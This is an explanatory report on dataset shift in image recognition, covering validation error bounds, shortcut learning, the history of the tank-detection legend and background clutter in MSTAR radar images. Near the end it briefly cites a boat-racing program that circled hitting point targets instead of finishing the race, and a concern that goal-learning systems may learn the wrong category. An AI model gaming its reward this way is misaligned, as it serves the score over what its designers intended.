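# Dataset shift in image recognition: the tank-detection story and why validation accuracy can collapse

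## What a validation score measures and what it does not

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model processes in use. In image recognition, the cause can be as ordinary as a new camera, another hospital or a different season. A model that labels nearly every picture correctly in its developers' tests may then mislabel a large share of the new pictures. Developers cannot foresee this from the test accuracy because of how they calculate that figure.

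An image classifier is a function that assigns a label to a picture. It takes the picture as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and outputs a probability for each possible class, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a modern neural network has millions or more of them. Developers set the parameters by supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled. The training program runs a small batch of labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct label a low probability. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. The network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, even one that has nothing to do with cats or dogs.

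High accuracy on the training images proves very little. A program can get a perfect score on them by storing every image with its label and looking up the answer, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes a real method with this property. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar stored image makes no errors on its training set, because each training image is most similar to itself.

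Developers therefore keep some labelled images, the validation set, out of training and score the finished model on them. Careful developers use two such sets, one for choosing among versions of a model and a final test set for a single last measurement; "validation set" covers both below, except where the difference matters. Seldin explains that replacing one validation image with a fresh image from the same source leaves the trained model unchanged, because training never used the validation set. The two images are interchangeable with respect to the model, so the average error on the validation set is an unbiased estimate of the error on fresh images. This reasoning fails for training images, because replacing one might have produced a different model.

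### The error bound and its condition

The argument rests on an assumption that statisticians shorten to "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed. Independence means that each image, together with its label, is a separate random draw, so that the outcome of one draw carries no information about the next. "Identically distributed" means that all the draws, for training, for validation and in later use, come from one probability distribution. Write P(x,y) for the probability of meeting image x with label y. The true error of a model is its rate of mistakes over an endless series of draws from P, and the measured error is its rate of mistakes on the n images of the validation set. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far apart the two can be:

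P(|measured error − true error| > e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

Here e is the chosen margin. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence, e = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 validation images, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points. If a network mislabels 80 of the 1,000, its true error lies between 3.7% and 12.3% with 95% confidence. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many images. *Dive into Deep Learning* calculates from the one-sided form of the inequality that a one-point margin takes roughly 15,000 images.

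If a classifier's true error were 3%, its chance of getting 100 independent images right would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%. A perfect score on 100 images therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, a true error much above 3%. Hoeffding's inequality alone would leave a margin of more than 12 points, because it uses only the fact that each image counts as zero mistakes or one, and ignores how little the results varied. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) compares a family of such bounds, some of which do account for the variation, and objects to reporting accuracy without any of them because the accuracy figure alone doesn't show how uncertain it is.

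These guarantees hold for any model, learning method and training set, as *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) stresses, so a developer need not understand what goes on inside the network. They do not hold for error measured on the training images, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows where the proof fails. If a model is fixed in advance, samples on which its measured error is far from its true error are rare. But training fits the model to the sample, and may produce a model for which that sample is one of the rare misleading ones.

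The developer has to supply a test set of independent draws from the distribution that matters, and *No Free Delivery Service* notes that nobody can guarantee this. Independence fails easily with images. Suppose the 1,000 validation pictures are 100 scenes with ten near-identical frames each, and the network gets all ten frames of a scene right or all ten wrong. The pictures then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent images, and the margin is 13.6 points instead of 4.3. Gorriz makes a related criticism of cross-validation, which is common with small collections. Developers split the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn and average the scores. Because the training sets overlap, the scores do not come from independent experiments, and splitting the data into more parts does not necessarily add evidence.

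A worse failure occurs when the other half of the assumption is false and the images the model receives after release come from a different distribution, Q. The inequality bounds only the error under P. A hundred correct answers out of a hundred on images from P limit the error under P to about 3%, but the error under Q could still be anything from 0 to 100%. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. An error of 3% becomes 97%, and inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. A larger validation set from the old source would not help, because even a million images would shrink the margin, to about 0.14 points, only for the error under P.

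The swapped labels also show that no method can protect a model against every conceivable shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes the theory of dataset shift as a way of stating, testing and exploiting assumptions about what changes and what stays the same. The usual classification of shifts is a list of such assumptions.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(x,y). Probability theory allows two ways of splitting that distribution into factors, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sorts the main kinds of shift by which factors change:

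P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y)

The joint probability of an image x and its label y can be written as P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). In the first, P(x) is the probability that image x turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is its correct label. In the second, P(y) is how common class y is, and P(x|y) is the probability of image x within that class.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same at night, but the model may fail to recognize one because training constrains its output only for images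 similar to the training images. Developers can sometimes compensate by giving more weight to training images that resemble the new ones, if the training set contains any.

Label shift is a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier on photographs of moles, half of them malignant, and a certain ragged outline is nine times as common among malignant moles as among benign ones. In that collection, a mole with a ragged outline has a 90% probability of being malignant. If the clinic then uses the classifier for general screening, where one mole in a hundred is malignant, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of about 8% for the same outline, even though malignant and benign moles each look the same as before. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that something similar happens whenever developers train a model on 1,000 images from each of 1,000 categories and then deploy it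 where some categories are far more common than others.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the correct label for the same picture changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates it with the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. The correct label for the same photograph of a glass of cola would be "soda" in one region and "pop" in another.

These categories can overlap. In the mole example P(y|x) also changed, from 90% to 8%, so it could be classed as concept shift. This report calls such a change label shift when the change in class frequencies fully explains it, and concept shift when it does not. The assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can even hold together if the image fully determines its label. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests choosing between them by asking what causes what. A disease causes its symptoms, so label shift is the natural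 assumption for diagnosis, whereas covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the label. Answering this question requires knowledge from outside the data. A developer with only unlabelled new images can see that P(x) has changed, but either kind of shift could have changed it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes this point explicitly for the setting it studies, where the data alone cannot distinguish the two.

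Authors do not agree on the names. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift (*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*). *Shift Happens* uses "concept shift" only when P(y|x) and P(x|y) both change while P(x) or P(y) stays the same. Authors disagree most about classes missing from the training set, such as a fox shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. Hodge and colleagues count an added class as label shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), the source of the fox example, counts it as concept shift, which it also calls semantic shift. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, "semantic shift" means nearly the opposite, a change in irrelevant circumstances while the underlying task stays the same. Below, "new class" means a class missing from training. Its appearance is a case of dataset shift, since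 P(x,y) has changed, but it belongs to none of the three kinds.

### Overfitting, leakage and adversarial examples

Other faults can also make a model do worse in use than in development, and they have different remedies. The most familiar is overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training images and does worse on any new images, even those from the same distribution. An untouched validation set therefore reveals overfitting.

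A validation set is no longer untouched once developers use it repeatedly. Seldin shows that if they score M models on it and keep the best, the probability that at least one score overstates its model's accuracy by e or more can be up to M times as large as for a single model. With 1,000 images, the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 3.9 percentage points for one model and 6.2 for the best of 100. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) quotes a warning about such reuse from a textbook that Duda and Hart published in 1973. In Seldin's account, whether a set's estimates are unbiased depends only on how people use the set, even if they call it a "test set".

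Leakage occurs when information about the validation images reaches the training process. Repeated scoring leaks information through the choices developers make in response to the scores. Information can also leak directly when copies of one photograph, or two scans of one patient, fall on both sides of the split, because the model can then score well by recognising what it has memorised. Keeping all images of a patient or scene on the same side prevents this.

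A second batch of labelled images would help distinguish these faults from dataset shift. If the developers collected it exactly as they collected the first, with the same cameras, places and habits, an overfitted model would do badly on it, and so would a model whose score came from leakage. A model vulnerable only to dataset shift would do as well as before, because both batches come from the same distribution.

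Adversarial examples are images that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a particular model gets them wrong. Tamang and colleagues cite them as evidence that even subtle changes in the distribution can disrupt an advanced classifier, and altered images do formally follow a different distribution. But an attacker searches for inputs on which the model fails, while nightfall or a new scanner changes images in ways that don't depend on the model. Resistance to an attacker and resistance to a new scanner therefore need separate tests.

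### Shortcuts

Even without overfitting, leakage or an attacker, a model can rely on the wrong evidence. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines a shortcut feature as one that helps a model do well on i.i.d. test data but fails when the test data differ systematically from the training data. Its toy example is a set of pictures of stars and moons in which the object's position happens to correlate with its class. A classifier could sort these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. People use shape, but a standard fully connected network trained on the pictures used position.

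The validation score could not have revealed this. When developers shuffle a collection and split it in two, every accidental pattern in how the pictures were made appears in both parts in about the same proportion. If the moons sit in one place in the training pictures, they sit there in the validation pictures too, so the rule based on position scores as well as the rule based on shape. Shuffling is good practice, and Seldin recommends it because files often arrive in a meaningless order. It also makes the error bound apply to the validation set, but it hides the shortcut. Seldin makes an exception for data with a time order, where training on the earlier part and validating on the later part gives some idea of how much things change over time. Even then, the validation score won't reveal an accidental pattern common to the whole collection.

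Validation can favour a network that relies on a shortcut. Suppose a cue introduced by accident during image collection matches the label in 98% of the images, while the intended feature allows 95% accuracy. Someone who compares two networks, one relying on each, will choose the one that uses the accidental cue if they go by validation score. Its 98% score is correct for images from that collection, but on new images where the cue is unrelated to the label and the two classes are equally common, the network is right half the time. This is covariate shift if the correct label for each whole image has not changed, even though the cue no longer predicts the label.

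Exposing a shortcut requires test pictures in which the cue no longer predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* proposes varying the size of the stars and moons at random, which makes the pixel-counting rule fail. The rule based on position would still work, so this kind of test exposes only the cues that somebody has thought of.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that some of its authors once advised. The startup was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and had taken its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, and held-out samples from the same data would have confirmed the result. In a vaguer example with images, which names no company, developers trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on pictures from a game engine. The detector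 did well on test pictures from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine drew every roadside with the same texture and the detector had come to depend on it. The book then states as fact, without a reference, that a US Army network meant to find tanks had learned to recognise shadows instead.

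## The story of the network that was meant to detect tanks

Lecturers, textbook authors and journalists have told the tank story since at least the early 1990s, usually without citing a source. In the fullest versions, such as the one Neil Fraser posted online in 1998, researchers working for the Pentagon take 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 photographs of trees with no tanks. They train a neural network on half of each group and lock the other half in a vault. Once the network classifies every training photograph correctly, they test it on the photographs from the vault, and it gets those right too. The Pentagon is pleased but slightly suspicious, and commissions a new set of photographs. The network's answers on these are random. Eventually somebody notices that the researchers photographed all the tanks on a cloudy day and all the empty woods on a sunny day, and that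 the network has been classifying the photographs by the colour of the sky.

### What a brightness rule scores

Whether or not this happened, the scores are possible. Suppose the network has learned the rule "dark means tank, bright means no tank". The rule gives the right answer for a dark picture with a tank and for a bright picture without one, and the wrong answer for every other picture. Its accuracy is therefore exactly the share of pictures in which brightness agrees with the label:

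accuracy = t · P(dark | tank) + (1 − t) · P(bright | no tank)

Let t be the share of pictures that contain a tank. In the first collection, every tank picture is dark and every empty one is bright, so both probabilities are 1 and the accuracy is 100%, both in the training half and in the vault. If the weather in the new pictures is unrelated to whether they contain a tank, and a share d of them is dark, the accuracy is td + (1 − t)(1 − d). With equal numbers of tank pictures and empty ones, the accuracy is 50% for any d. If the second photographer took the tank pictures in sunshine and the empty ones under cloud, the same network would score 0%.

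The 50% figure depends on having equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks. Suppose instead that one new picture in ten contains a tank and three in ten are dark, whether or not they contain one. The rule then scores 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 66%. Someone might mistake this for a weak ability to detect tanks, but a program that always answered "no tank" would score 90%.

The perfect score on the 100 vault photographs is too good to be luck, but it is evidence only about photographs from the same source. The researchers in the story had 200 photographs but only two days of weather. If half of all days are cloudy and the two days are picked independently, they will differ in weather half the time, and brightness will then be a false cue that separates the two groups perfectly. Taking more photographs on the same two days wouldn't help. Using ten days for the tanks and ten others for the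 empty woods would cut the chance of a perfect split by weather to 2 × (1/2)^20, or about one in 524,000.

The step from the first collection to the Pentagon's is a covariate shift, since any given photograph keeps its correct label.

### Thirty years of retellings

The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions of the story and tried to find the event behind them. The oldest printed version in the collection is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart. They introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks as models of thought). Hubert Dreyfus retold it in nearly the same words in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, published the same year, but left out "legend". The 1972 edition of that book doesn't contain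 the story.

The story was circulating a little earlier. A television documentary broadcast in November 1991 included a similar account. One reader told Gwern of hearing it from a lecturer in 1990, and the computational linguist Chris Brew remembers a version from 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

Most of the details vary from one telling to another. These eight examples all come from Gwern's collection:

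| Teller | Task | Cue the network used | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with or without half-hidden tanks | Sunshine and shadows | More photographs of the same woods |
| Fernando Pereira, online forum, 1994 | Scenes with or without tanks | Average brightness | New images from the client |
| Rice University lecture, 2002 | Friendly or enemy tanks, in the 1991 Gulf War | Clear publicity shots against fuzzy spy photographs | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
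| Katherine Hayles, essay, 2006 | Real or plywood tanks | Clouds | A third set with both kinds in one landscape |
| Gordon Rugg, statistics textbook, 2007 | NATO or Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against winter on the steppes | A live demonstration for the military |
| Marvin Minsky, video, 2011 | Forest with or without camouflaged tanks | Darker film | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Blay Whitby, introduction to AI, 2012 | A firing range with or without tanks | Angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | The program answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |
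| Tomaso Poggio, newspaper interview, 2017 | American or Russian tanks | Brightness | Analysts noticed later |

Even the versions that blame the weather disagree about it. The Dreyfus brothers put the tanks in sunshine, and Fraser put them under cloud.

Some tellers also confuse overfitting with dataset shift. Gwern points out that in certain versions the network fails on ordinary held-out photographs, which is a sign of overfitting. In a 2001 book on cellular automata, Andrew Ilachinski describes a network that learns every image in its database and then does no better than chance on images outside the training set. He attributes this to the tanks appearing mostly under heavy cloud or in shadow. But that cue would also have worked on other images from the same collection, so it can explain the failure only if the new photographs came from somewhere else, as they do in Fraser's version.

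None of the versions leads back to a report or a named laboratory. Writers who cite a source cite a recent one, such as Dreyfus. Several tellers say the story may be apocryphal, and Pereira asked in 1994 whether anybody knew if it had really happened. Others are more confident than their evidence allows. Linda Null and Julie Lobur, for example, write in a computer architecture textbook that the US military carried out exactly this project.

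Gwern contrasts this with another AI legend, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That story badly distorts a real proposal from 1955, in which ten researchers hoped for a significant advance in two months. A search for an equally solid origin of the tank story turned up one real project and the recollections of two old men.

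### A question from the audience

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories about perceptrons, an early type of neural network, in a video from January 2011. A friend in Italy had trained one to tell Bach's chorales from chorales by conservatory students, using pictures of the scores. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner of the page differed between the two sets, and his friend confirmed that the perceptron had used them. The second story was about a perceptron meant to detect tanks in a forest. The researchers had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron had measured the total amount of light.

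Minsky witnessed the first case. He named no institute, researcher or year for the second, so his account of it adds a new cue to the collection but no evidence.

Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who ran an imaging company in Los Angeles in the early 1960s, said the story came from him. In February 2013 he wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI who had often retold it. Fredkin recalled that about half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a "random net" that learned to detect tanks in a picture. Afterwards he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them was from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

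This is first-hand testimony, though fifty years old, and it describes an objection. Fredkin didn't write that anyone, including the Pentagon, had tested the idea. Gwern infers that nobody ever confirmed it, since Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would have heard. The inference is reasonable but not strong, because military sponsors could keep results secret, as they did with the project that best fits Fredkin's description.

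### Philco's tank detector

That project belonged to the Philco Corporation in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania, which worked for the US Army on screening aerial photographs. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) outlines the project's two-level method for finding complex targets. At the first level, a set of functions makes small decisions about local areas of the picture. These functions are designed from samples of targets and of other images. The second level combines the decisions into one answer.

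Kanal and Randall explained the reasons for this design in a 1968 paper with their colleague T. J. Harley, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). At a resolution of one foot, a tank with a small border fills an area of 12 by 25 picture elements, or 300 numbers. A quadratic function of 300 inputs has close to 45,000 coefficients, far too many to estimate from the few available photographs of enemy tanks. In their example, they therefore divided the area into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 elements. Each block has its own function of 30 inputs, and a final function combines the 27 results. They calculated the weights statistically and saw little point in the step-by-step training that learning machines used, so their system was a neural network only in a loose sense.

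They were also strict about testing. The 1968 paper compares scores on design samples with scores on independent test samples, and warns that design samples make a system look better than it is. To show with 95% confidence that a machine finds 95% of targets, they required it to recognise 59 in a row, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. They were unimpressed by reports of 99.9% accuracy because their machine had to check a million positions in each photograph, in 60 orientations, for 100 kinds of target. That makes six billion decisions per photograph, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean six million false alarms.

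The researchers would not have treated a perfect score on 100 photographs as conclusive, but they did not require the test photographs to span different weather or seasons.

Gwern finds that the 1964 paper resembles the legend in some ways, including the number of images. It contains no mention of a failure or of trials in the field, however, and the photographs seem to come from low altitude, without clouds and in similar light. The method also worked on images reduced to black and white. An earlier Philco report for the Army, by Harley (1962) and four colleagues, covers ways of correcting photographs for brightness beforehand. One of them is the Laplacian, an operation that replaces each pixel with a comparison to its neighbours:

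L = (above + below + left + right) − 4 × centre

If a pixel has value 100 and its four neighbours are all 60, L is 240 − 400 = −160. Adding 50 to every pixel, as brighter light might, gives 440 − 600, which is also −160. The absolute brightness level cancels out, so a classifier that receives only L cannot use it.

The Laplacian doesn't protect against every change in lighting. If the light doubles every pixel value instead of adding to it, L doubles too, and a difference in contrast survives unless a later step removes it. Sunshine also casts shadows, and the Laplacian keeps their outlines because it responds to edges. It would have removed the cue that Fredkin suspected, but perhaps not the shadows in the Dreyfus version. In the essay's introduction, Gwern writes that the project could not have run into the problem because its researchers had constructed their training data correctly. Gwern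 later says only that it isn't clear whether their method could have learned overall brightness, and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

Laveen Kanal described the tank project in 1991, in the foreword to a book on neural networks. He recalled that the method had worked well enough in practice for the Army agency to classify the final reports, although the work had not been secret before. The money promised for the next stage then went to a rival group that used optical filtering. Kanal was recalling his own work after almost thirty years, and outsiders could not check it because of the secrecy, but he is the only participant on record and he remembered the project as a success.

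### From question to legend

In Gwern's reconstruction, Kanal and Randall present their work sometime between 1960 and 1963. Fredkin, in the audience, asks whether the machine has only learned brightness, and nobody can answer on the spot. People repeat the question to colleagues and eventually start to state it as a finding. The Army's secrecy keeps the Philco group from correcting the rumour. Later tellers need to explain how the researchers discovered their mistake, so they invent the vault and the second set of photographs. Dreyfus eventually prints a version that others copy.

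Testimony supports two parts of this, Fredkin's question and the classified reports. The rest is conjecture, including the speaker's identity. One piece of evidence favours Philco. The 1968 paper in Agrawala cites a talk by Kanal and Randall, "Target Detection in Aerial Photography", at the electronics convention WESCON on 26 August 1964. The convention met in Los Angeles that week, according to GRID-Bulletin's *WESCON '64* (1964). The city matches Fredkin's memory and the year nearly does, but he named neither the meeting nor the speaker.

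His phrase "random net" suggests that the network was not Philco's. Kanal and Randall laid out their blocks deliberately and calculated the weights, whereas Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, connected its first layer at random. Other groups were also working on the problem. In an old study that SRI (2021), a Californian research institute, has put online, its engineers removed the grey tones from aerial photographs and built a small pattern-recognition machine. Two declassified papers are also relevant. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* covers experiments with reconnaissance images, and the *Report on Perceptron (Sanitized) and Conflex (Sanitized) Concerning Automated Image Recognition* partly discusses which image-recognition programme deserved funding. Fredkin could have heard a speaker from any of these groups.

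Secrecy is also a limited explanation. Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper was public, and they wrote about target detection again in 1968, so they had chances to answer any rumour that had reached them.

The usual version of the story is therefore not based on any known event, and the perfect score, the Pentagon's test and the discovery are probably inventions. Some other laboratory may have built a perceptron that measured brightness, but Gwern and several others searched for more than five years without finding one.

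### What people have used the story to argue

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told the tank story to support a claim about common sense. Many rules fit any set of examples, they argued, just as a number sequence in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation. People agree on the continuation because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that separates sunny woods from cloudy ones has also generalised, but by a rule that no person had in mind. To generalise as people do, they concluded, a network would need the human brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and even human socialisation.

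Their premise is correct, and the network in the previous section that sorted stars and moons by position is a real example, but their conclusion goes too far. A person given the two piles of photographs without hearing the word "tank" might also answer "sunny and cloudy", because the photographs did not contain the information needed to decide between the two rules. Adding a few photographs of tanks in sunshine would have provided it, without any change to the network or any socialization. The Dreyfus brothers could reply that somebody must first think of the weather, and that this takes common sense. That is true, but the photographer can supply the common sense instead of the network.

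Yudkowsky retold the story in 2008 to discuss how machines learn categories, and warned readers that it might not be true. Sorting the 200 photographs by "cloudy" gives the same result as sorting them by "tank", so a network that classifies them all correctly could have learned either category. The worry for AI safety is that a system that learns its goals from examples could learn a category that matches the intended one during training but differs from it once circumstances change.

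This argument depends only on such a failure being possible, which the brightness arithmetic shows, so it holds even if the story is untrue. The story can't show how often such failures happen. It is also a poor model for disaster, since the Pentagon discovers the fault with one more set of photographs and nobody is harmed. Anyone who extends the argument to dangerous systems has to show separately that such a test would be unavailable or would come too late.

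Gwern wants people to stop telling the story, partly because it makes dataset bias, a systematic peculiarity in how a dataset was collected, look worse than it is. Developers routinely use image networks in new settings with considerable success, and if dataset bias often made systems useless, people would have plenty of real examples to cite instead of a fictional one. In tests by Torralba and Efros (2011), classifiers lost accuracy on datasets collected by other people, but no classifier's accuracy fell close to zero.

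The argument has some force against the complete collapse described in the legend. It is weaker as an estimate of how common the problem is, because a company that discovers a false cue before release has little reason to report it. Gwern also lists a number of real cases. In a competition to identify fish in photographs, Gidi Shperber's first network did extremely well and then failed on the organisers' validation images, because it had been identifying the species from the boat in the picture. In the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack tanks, using its own vehicles for practice, and in battle the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, apparently because they recognised the fuel. Gwern objects that ordinary held-out data caught most of the errors on the list, but this is reassuring only if the held-out data were collected under different conditions, such as on another boat or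 another day.

A second reason is that modern networks would rarely make this particular mistake. Developers often standardise images, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness, and train on randomly brightened or darkened copies. Convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the whole picture, are better suited to detecting edges than to measuring average brightness. Training usually starts from parameters learned on a large and varied collection of images. Developers can also draw heatmaps of the pixels that influenced an answer. In a similar test, Henderson and Rothe (2017) covered parts of a picture of a tank. Covering the treads affected a standard network's answer, but covering the sky made little difference.

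All this makes average brightness a less likely cue, but standardising removes brightness only if developers adjust each image by its own mean. Many instead subtract one fixed mean from every image, which leaves dark pictures darker than bright ones. These measures don't remove most of the other cues in the table. Shadows, trees and blur consist of edges and textures, which convolutional networks detect well. Researchers have also measured how far vehicle classifiers rely on the background in radar images. Gwern concedes that networks can learn such cues, and cites a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which a convolutional network may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

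Third, Gwern worries more about objectives that are themselves wrong. In one boat-racing game, a program earned points for hitting targets, so it went round in circles hitting them instead of finishing the race. More representative data would not have helped, and a better learning algorithm would only have exploited the points more thoroughly. Dataset bias, by contrast, tends to be self-limiting, because each mistake made in use provides a new training example.

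More varied photographs would have fixed the tank network, and the boat race does need a different remedy. But Gwern gives no count to support the claim that wrong objectives are far more common. Mistakes also become training examples only if someone notices them and labels them correctly. For example, a photo-interpreter who never looks at the frames a screening machine rejects will not find the tanks it missed.

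### Insects in alcohol and wolves in snow

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described a case from his own laboratory that resembles the legend. His group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, stored in boxes sorted by class. The students he hired to photograph them worked through one box at a time, so each class was photographed on its own day or days. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they looked different from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then the group made a saliency map, a type of heatmap, and saw that the network was using the bubbles, not the insects, to classify the images.

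This is the two-day design of the tank story with 54 classes instead of two, and held-out photographs from the same sessions would have had the same bubbles. Dietterich, whom Gwern quotes, advises randomising even without knowing what one is controlling for. If the students had drawn vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with every class, and a rule based on bubbles would have been right about one time in 54, even if nobody had thought of bubbles beforehand. This also weakens the reply the Dreyfus brothers could make, since a shuffled order protects against cues that common sense has missed. But shuffling works only for conditions that vary during the photography, and a laboratory with one camera and one lamp cannot vary either.

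Dietterich's account is a short recollection without accuracy figures, but he was there, and he tells it against himself.

The other well-known story of this kind is about a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It comes from *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), in which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method for estimating which parts of an image led a classifier to its answer. They trained the bad classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would detect the fault. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants identified the snow as the cue, with much more certainty than before, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier can learn to rely on snow and that an explanation helps people notice, but it doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. People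 often retell the story as an accident anyway. Gwern found an example from June 2017, an article by Evgeniy Nikolaychuk in which the dogs stand on grass, the wolves stand on snow, and the difference is unplanned.

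## Military and civilian vehicles in radar images

The tank story is unverified, but radar engineers have documented the same kind of fault in their own test data. They have known since 2004 that a program can tell apart the military vehicles in a standard collection of radar images by the ground around them. Later experiments measured how much a network can learn from that ground alone, and how its accuracy changes when the ground does.

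The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path into one image, as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Each pixel shows how strongly a small patch of ground or metal reflected the pulses. The radar works at night and through cloud, so the sunny and cloudy skies of the tank story can't serve as a cue. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divide such an image into three regions. The vehicle is a group of bright points in the centre. The dark shadow behind it is where the vehicle blocked the pulses. The rest is clutter, the irregular echo of the surrounding ground.

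### The MSTAR benchmark

Most research on recognising vehicles in radar images uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a dataset that Sandia National Laboratory collected in the 1990s. The usual version has ten vehicle classes, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes the standard test. Networks train on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17°, meaning that the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal, and are scored on 3,203 images taken at 15°. According to the serial numbers, both sets show the same individual vehicles, and most of the public images come from a single grassy site.

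Networks now score about 99% on this test. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list "background correlation" among the dataset's flaws, because programs can score well even when the vehicle is missing from the image. All the ground is flat grassland, but Li and colleagues point out that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the echo. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, or the aircraft flew past each on a different day, a network could identify the vehicle by the grass, much as Dietterich's insects could be identified by the bubbles. Nobody outside the project can check whether this happened, because the details of how the images were collected are not public.

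*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint with public code, recounts the history of the discovery. Schumacher and Rosenbach showed in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting background clutter shared by the training and test images. They warned against assuming that results on the MSTAR dataset would hold in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it still identified over 40% of the vehicles correctly. Despite these warnings, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than half of all studies on the subject still rely on MSTAR.

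### Hiding the vehicle, then hiding everything else

Shaya repeated the test with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022 that had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. In the background-only control, a black square covers the vehicle in every image, while in the vehicle-only control, everything outside such a square is black. Each control has its own network, trained and tested on images masked in the same way. A network trained on whole images might fail on masked ones only because its training images had no large black areas.

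Shaya covered the vehicles with a square mask of one size for every image in a given test. If the mask had followed each vehicle's outline, a network could have told a bus from a small car by the shape of the hole. He also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, because otherwise the brightness of the hidden vehicle would have influenced them.

On whole MSTAR images, the network scored 99.1%. With the central 96 × 96 pixels blacked out, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide, it still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. With only the central 64 × 64 pixels visible, it scored 98.5%. Each of the network's scores is an average over three training runs.

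The frame may still contain information about the vehicle, because the end of the vehicle's shadow could reach it in some images. At a depression angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 9.3 metres long (2.5 / tan 15°). Shadows are informative: Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% from the shadow alone in 2018. But if shadows accounted for most of the background score, enlarging the square from 64 to 96 pixels should have lowered it a good deal, and it fell only from 74.9% to 73.3%.

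The scores of 73.3% and 98.5% show that the vehicle and the ground each contain enough information to identify most vehicles. They aren't shares of the 99.1%, since they add up to far more than 100%. A network trained on whole MSTAR images could get 99% by using the vehicle, the ground or both, so its score doesn't show whether it relied on the ground as a shortcut.

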